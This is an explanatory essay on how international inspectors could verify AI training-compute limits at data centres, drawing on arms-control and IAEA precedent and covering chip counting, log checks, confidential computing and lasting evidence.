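Past treaties offer some guidance on who should inspect AI facilities. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026 and published it in June. They recorded whether states had inspected each other, created a new inspectorate or used an existing one.

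In treaties between two countries, states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Institutions supplied the inspectors for 4.9% of the mechanisms in those treaties, compared with 47.4% in treaties with more members. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a treaty partner. All ten clauses protecting satellites and other national surveillance from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in two-country treaties.

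The percentages match 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties and 18 of 38 in larger treaties, for a total of 99 mechanisms. If those are the real counts, institutions supplied the inspectors for slightly less than half of the mechanisms even in the larger treaties. One treaty can contribute several mechanisms, so the study has far fewer than 99 independent cases. Its published findings describe what states have agreed to, not which inspectors were better at catching violations.

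Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have been reluctant to request them when the suspect has a powerful ally. Automatic inspections would bypass the Council's veto in the draft treaty, but inspectors would also visit compliant sites whose power use looked unusual.

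They also list differences between AI and the weapons in their data. Sarin, unlike an AI chip, has no civilian use. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to keep good staff. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

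In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to compare a state's reports with inspection results and other information, looked for an AI equivalent of each, and judged how feasible each equivalent was technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready.

The paper discusses three of the tools in detail:

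- Krawec rates a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them.
- Voluntary reports by AI companies, for example on misuse or outside audits, get a medium rating because they depend on the companies' goodwill.
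- A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre gets a low rating, because no central body has the power to demand one.

These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and nobody has tested the AI versions. But of the three, the inventory is the most useful inside a building and the furthest from being available.

### What a company can fairly protect

An AI company's most valuable secrets are its model weights and training methods. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, and a training method can help a competitor build a better model. The company also holds customer data, which it may have promised to keep private.

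How the company arranges and connects its chips can reveal part of a training method. Details of locks, guard rotas and network defences would help a thief. The site's location can be sensitive too. The draft treaty favours concentrating chips partly because that makes them easier to disable, and it would allow military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. A government might therefore see a list of its data centres as a list of targets, as Iran apparently does with its remaining nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. They consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than what the chips do.

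How much a company has to reveal depends on what the inspectors want to know:

| Question | What the inspectors need | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Is the building a data centre? | A short walk along an agreed route | Everything on the chips, and most of the layout |
| How much computing could it do? | The number and type of chips | Weights, methods and customer data |
| Who used the chips? | Customers' names and the chip-hours each bought | The content of the customers' work |
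| Did any training run exceed the limit? | Proof of what the chips did in each period | Weights and data, if a trusted machine does the checking |
| Did the company use a banned training method? | The training code | Little of the method, unless a program can do the checking |
| Is the model dangerous? | The model's answers to test questions | The weights |

Inspectors can already answer the questions about the building, its capacity and its users without seeing any of the company's main technical secrets. Sometimes those answers are enough. Even at their full 8-bit speed, 500 H100s can perform only about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If the limit is 10²⁵ and the building has no link to other sites, inspectors can rule out a violation in that period by counting the chips.

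The other questions are about the computing itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could put its secrets into a machine that both sides trust and that outputs only a tiny amount of information, such as "pass" or "fail". This protects weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so 10,000 yes-or-no answers would reveal almost nothing about them. It protects methods less well, because a competitor could learn which technique the company uses from a single "yes" to a well-chosen question. The company could ask to see the questions first, but that would let it prepare its answers.

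### From the request to the door

Nobody has yet carried out a full inspection of this kind at an AI company. IAEA practice and the AI proposals suggest a sequence of steps, some of which inspectors could follow now if they had the right to enter.

Inspectors would begin with a written request that asks one narrow question, such as whether the building took part in a training run above 10²⁵ operations between 1 March and 31 May. This needs no new technology, and it gives the company grounds to refuse to show anything irrelevant. But too narrow a question can miss a violation, so the request should cover any linked sites and a period long enough to include a whole run.

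The request also tells a dishonest owner what to delete, so an order to preserve records and equipment has to arrive with it. The order should cover records of which jobs ran on which chips, saved copies of models, door records and the chips themselves. The company can immediately give inspectors a "hash" of each file, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents. The hash does not reveal what is in a large log, but it will no longer match if anyone changes the log later. Hashing is old and reliable, but a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since the company calculated the code. The company may have falsified or deleted records before that.

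The searches that the draft treaty allows during the 24-hour wait would help stop someone from removing racks of chips. They would do much less to protect data, which an owner can delete on site or send out over a cable. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could ask the owner to switch everything off, but an honest cloud company would then have to cut off its customers, so copying records is usually fairer.

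The deadline has to be short because chips work fast. Separately from its inspection rules, the draft treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and 5 days to explain. The 20,000 H100s in the warehouse example could finish a run at the draft's limit in about 35 hours, before the country had to acknowledge the concern. In 168 days, they could perform more than 10²⁶ operations. A deadline would also need an agreed penalty for missing it, or a company could treat it as the start of a negotiation.

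Before anyone enters, the company should choose from a list of protective measures. Some, such as fixed routes and escorts, can come from managed access at nuclear plants. The company could also cover the cables, keep inspectors' phones outside and have its own engineer type the commands. A company that chose its own protections would find it harder to claim later that the inspection threatened its secrets. Inspectors still have to reject any combination that would keep them from answering their question.

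One of the newer options is confidential computing, a security feature of some chips. Each side supplies encrypted data that only one particular program can open. Both sides can read the program beforehand, and the chip signs the result to confirm that this program produced it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, Britain's AI Security Institute used some existing versions to run safety tests confidentially. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions, and a government could also tamper with chips made on its territory. For now, it would be risky for a company to rely on this feature to protect its weights from a hostile state.

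### Inside the building

Inspectors would first count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. The draft treaty would require countries to update such registers at least every 90 days and to include how the chips are connected. The company might prefer to reveal those connections only on site. Counting is already feasible, and inspectors don't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large hall are not on the register, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

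Inspectors should also pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, because a missing chip may be in use at a hidden site. Labels can be false, so inspectors need to check them against the manufacturer's sales records. Chips that can prove their identity with a secret digital key would be harder to fake, if the key were secure. Inspectors still can't count chips in a building they don't know about.

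The company then submits logs declaring what its chips did, and inspectors compare them with power and network records. Power meters alone can show whether the chips were busy when the logs show them idle. Network records help inspectors tell training from running a finished model, because training with 2025 methods sends much more data between chips. This may change as developers find ways to train over slower connections.

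Researchers still have to work out how much power a declared job should use, and build sensors that neither side can tamper with. Even a 10% error in the measurements at the 26 MW warehouse could hide a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days, which is below a limit of 10²⁵ but six times a limit of 10²⁴.

A device that reads the traffic between chips would reveal more, but that traffic can include the secrets the company most wants to protect, so a secure machine would have to analyse it on site. UNSCOM's equipment in Iraq contained hidden antennas, so the company would also want to examine the device before anyone installed it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have vetted, but engineers have not yet developed suitable ones or the software to interpret the data they collect.

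Inspectors could check the logs by re-running a sample of the work. Suppose the company says that a training run went through 1,000 stages and that it saved a copy of the model at the end of each. The inspectors pick a stage at random, and a trusted machine starts from the previous saved copy, repeats the declared calculation with the declared data and compares the result with the copy saved at the end of that stage. If the company has falsified 50 of the 1,000 stages, re-running 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of picking at least one false stage. This takes 6% of the original computing, and nobody has to look at the weights.

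The main obstacles are practical. Inspectors need a computing cluster that both sides can secure, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so a re-run may not exactly match the original result. The comparison has to allow for small differences, which a cheat could exploit. Baker and colleagues also see a need for tests to detect code and data designed to fool the re-run. A cloud company may not have its customers' code, so inspectors would have to approach the customers too.

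Re-running work can confirm only what the company has declared. If the company left a forbidden run out of the logs, every sample could still match. Inspectors also need the power and network records, to check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues think that determined states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

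### Interviews and the final report

Interviews need no new technology. Inspectors can ask several engineers separately what a hall was doing in April and compare their answers with the logs. The draft treaty estimates that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers between them, so inspectors could identify many of the people worth interviewing. Inspectors can protect secrets by asking which jobs ran and for how long, but not how the training method works.

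Interviews can fail if the staff have agreed on a story or are afraid. The draft would let a researcher's home government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but this could discourage the researcher from speaking freely, as Iraqi officials did by coughing when a scientist said too much. The draft would also prohibit retaliation against people who report violations, cancel any secrecy contract that prevented them from reporting, and offer them asylum. These protections would help employees most if they could leave the country with their families.

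The final report should give only the answer to the written question. It should allow three results: the evidence supports the company's account, the evidence contradicts it, or the inspectors could not tell. Without the third option, inspectors might clear a company because a sensor had failed. Even a short answer can reveal something. If the report confirms a very large training run, competitors can infer that a new model is probably on its way.

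A report this brief is hard for anyone else to check. ElBaradei's reports on Kalaye were long enough for outside experts to compare Iran's statements with the evidence, and few people would have accepted a one-word verdict on Iran. A company and the inspectorate could seal the detailed evidence at the site, just as reference photographs are kept under seal at enrichment plants, so that a second team can examine it if either side disputes the result.

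### What lasts after the computing stops

At Kalaye the IAEA could afford some delay because uranium particles stayed in the building. Computing leaves nothing similar. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the next job overwrites them anyway. The evidence that does last is mostly elsewhere:

| Evidence | Who has it | Likely state after 168 days | What it can show |
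|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory and network traffic | The owner | Gone, unless someone recorded it | Exactly what the chips were doing |
| Job logs and saved copies of a model in training | The owner | Intact, deleted or rewritten | Which runs took place |
| Chip sales and electricity bills | Suppliers and utilities | Intact | How much computing was possible |
| Staff memories and notes | Current and former staff | Mostly available, less exact | What the work was for |
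| The finished model | The owner, and perhaps the public | Probably kept, possibly in another country | That someone trained it |

Purchases and bills are the most reliable of these because the owner can't easily change them. At 26 MW, a site would use about 56,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days, and the utility would probably keep the bill for years. But a bill for a forbidden training run looks the same as one for ordinary cloud work. Staff can sometimes help show which it was. At Kalaye, the former head of centrifuge research still had personal notebooks, though he produced them only after Iran had admitted the tests.

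The closest equivalent to the uranium particles is the model itself. Iran had no reason to keep the particles, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will want to keep it and use it. Inspectors can work out the number of weights from the size of the file, without reading the weights themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights would therefore pass 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Inspectors would need another way to find the number of tokens.

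The model's abilities are a weaker clue. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, reaching the same level two years from now might take about 1.1 × 10²⁴, so an impressive model does not prove that its developer broke the limit.

Inspectors also can't tell from a finished model where the company trained it, whereas the particles at Kalaye linked undeclared uranium to a particular workshop. An owner can move a model to another country in hours and claim that someone else trained it there. After a delay like the one at Kalaye, inspectors could probably still show that a building had held thousands of busy AI chips, but they might no longer be able to show what the chips had computed.

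Lasting evidence of computing has to be recorded while the chips are running. A declared data centre could send the inspectorate a hash of its logs every hour, so that any later change to them could be detected, and sealed meters could store power readings that the owner cannot edit. The IAEA already relies on continuous monitoring at nuclear plants, with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. An undeclared site would have none of this, so inspectors would have to get in before the owner erased the logs, or depend on suppliers, utilities and people who had worked there.
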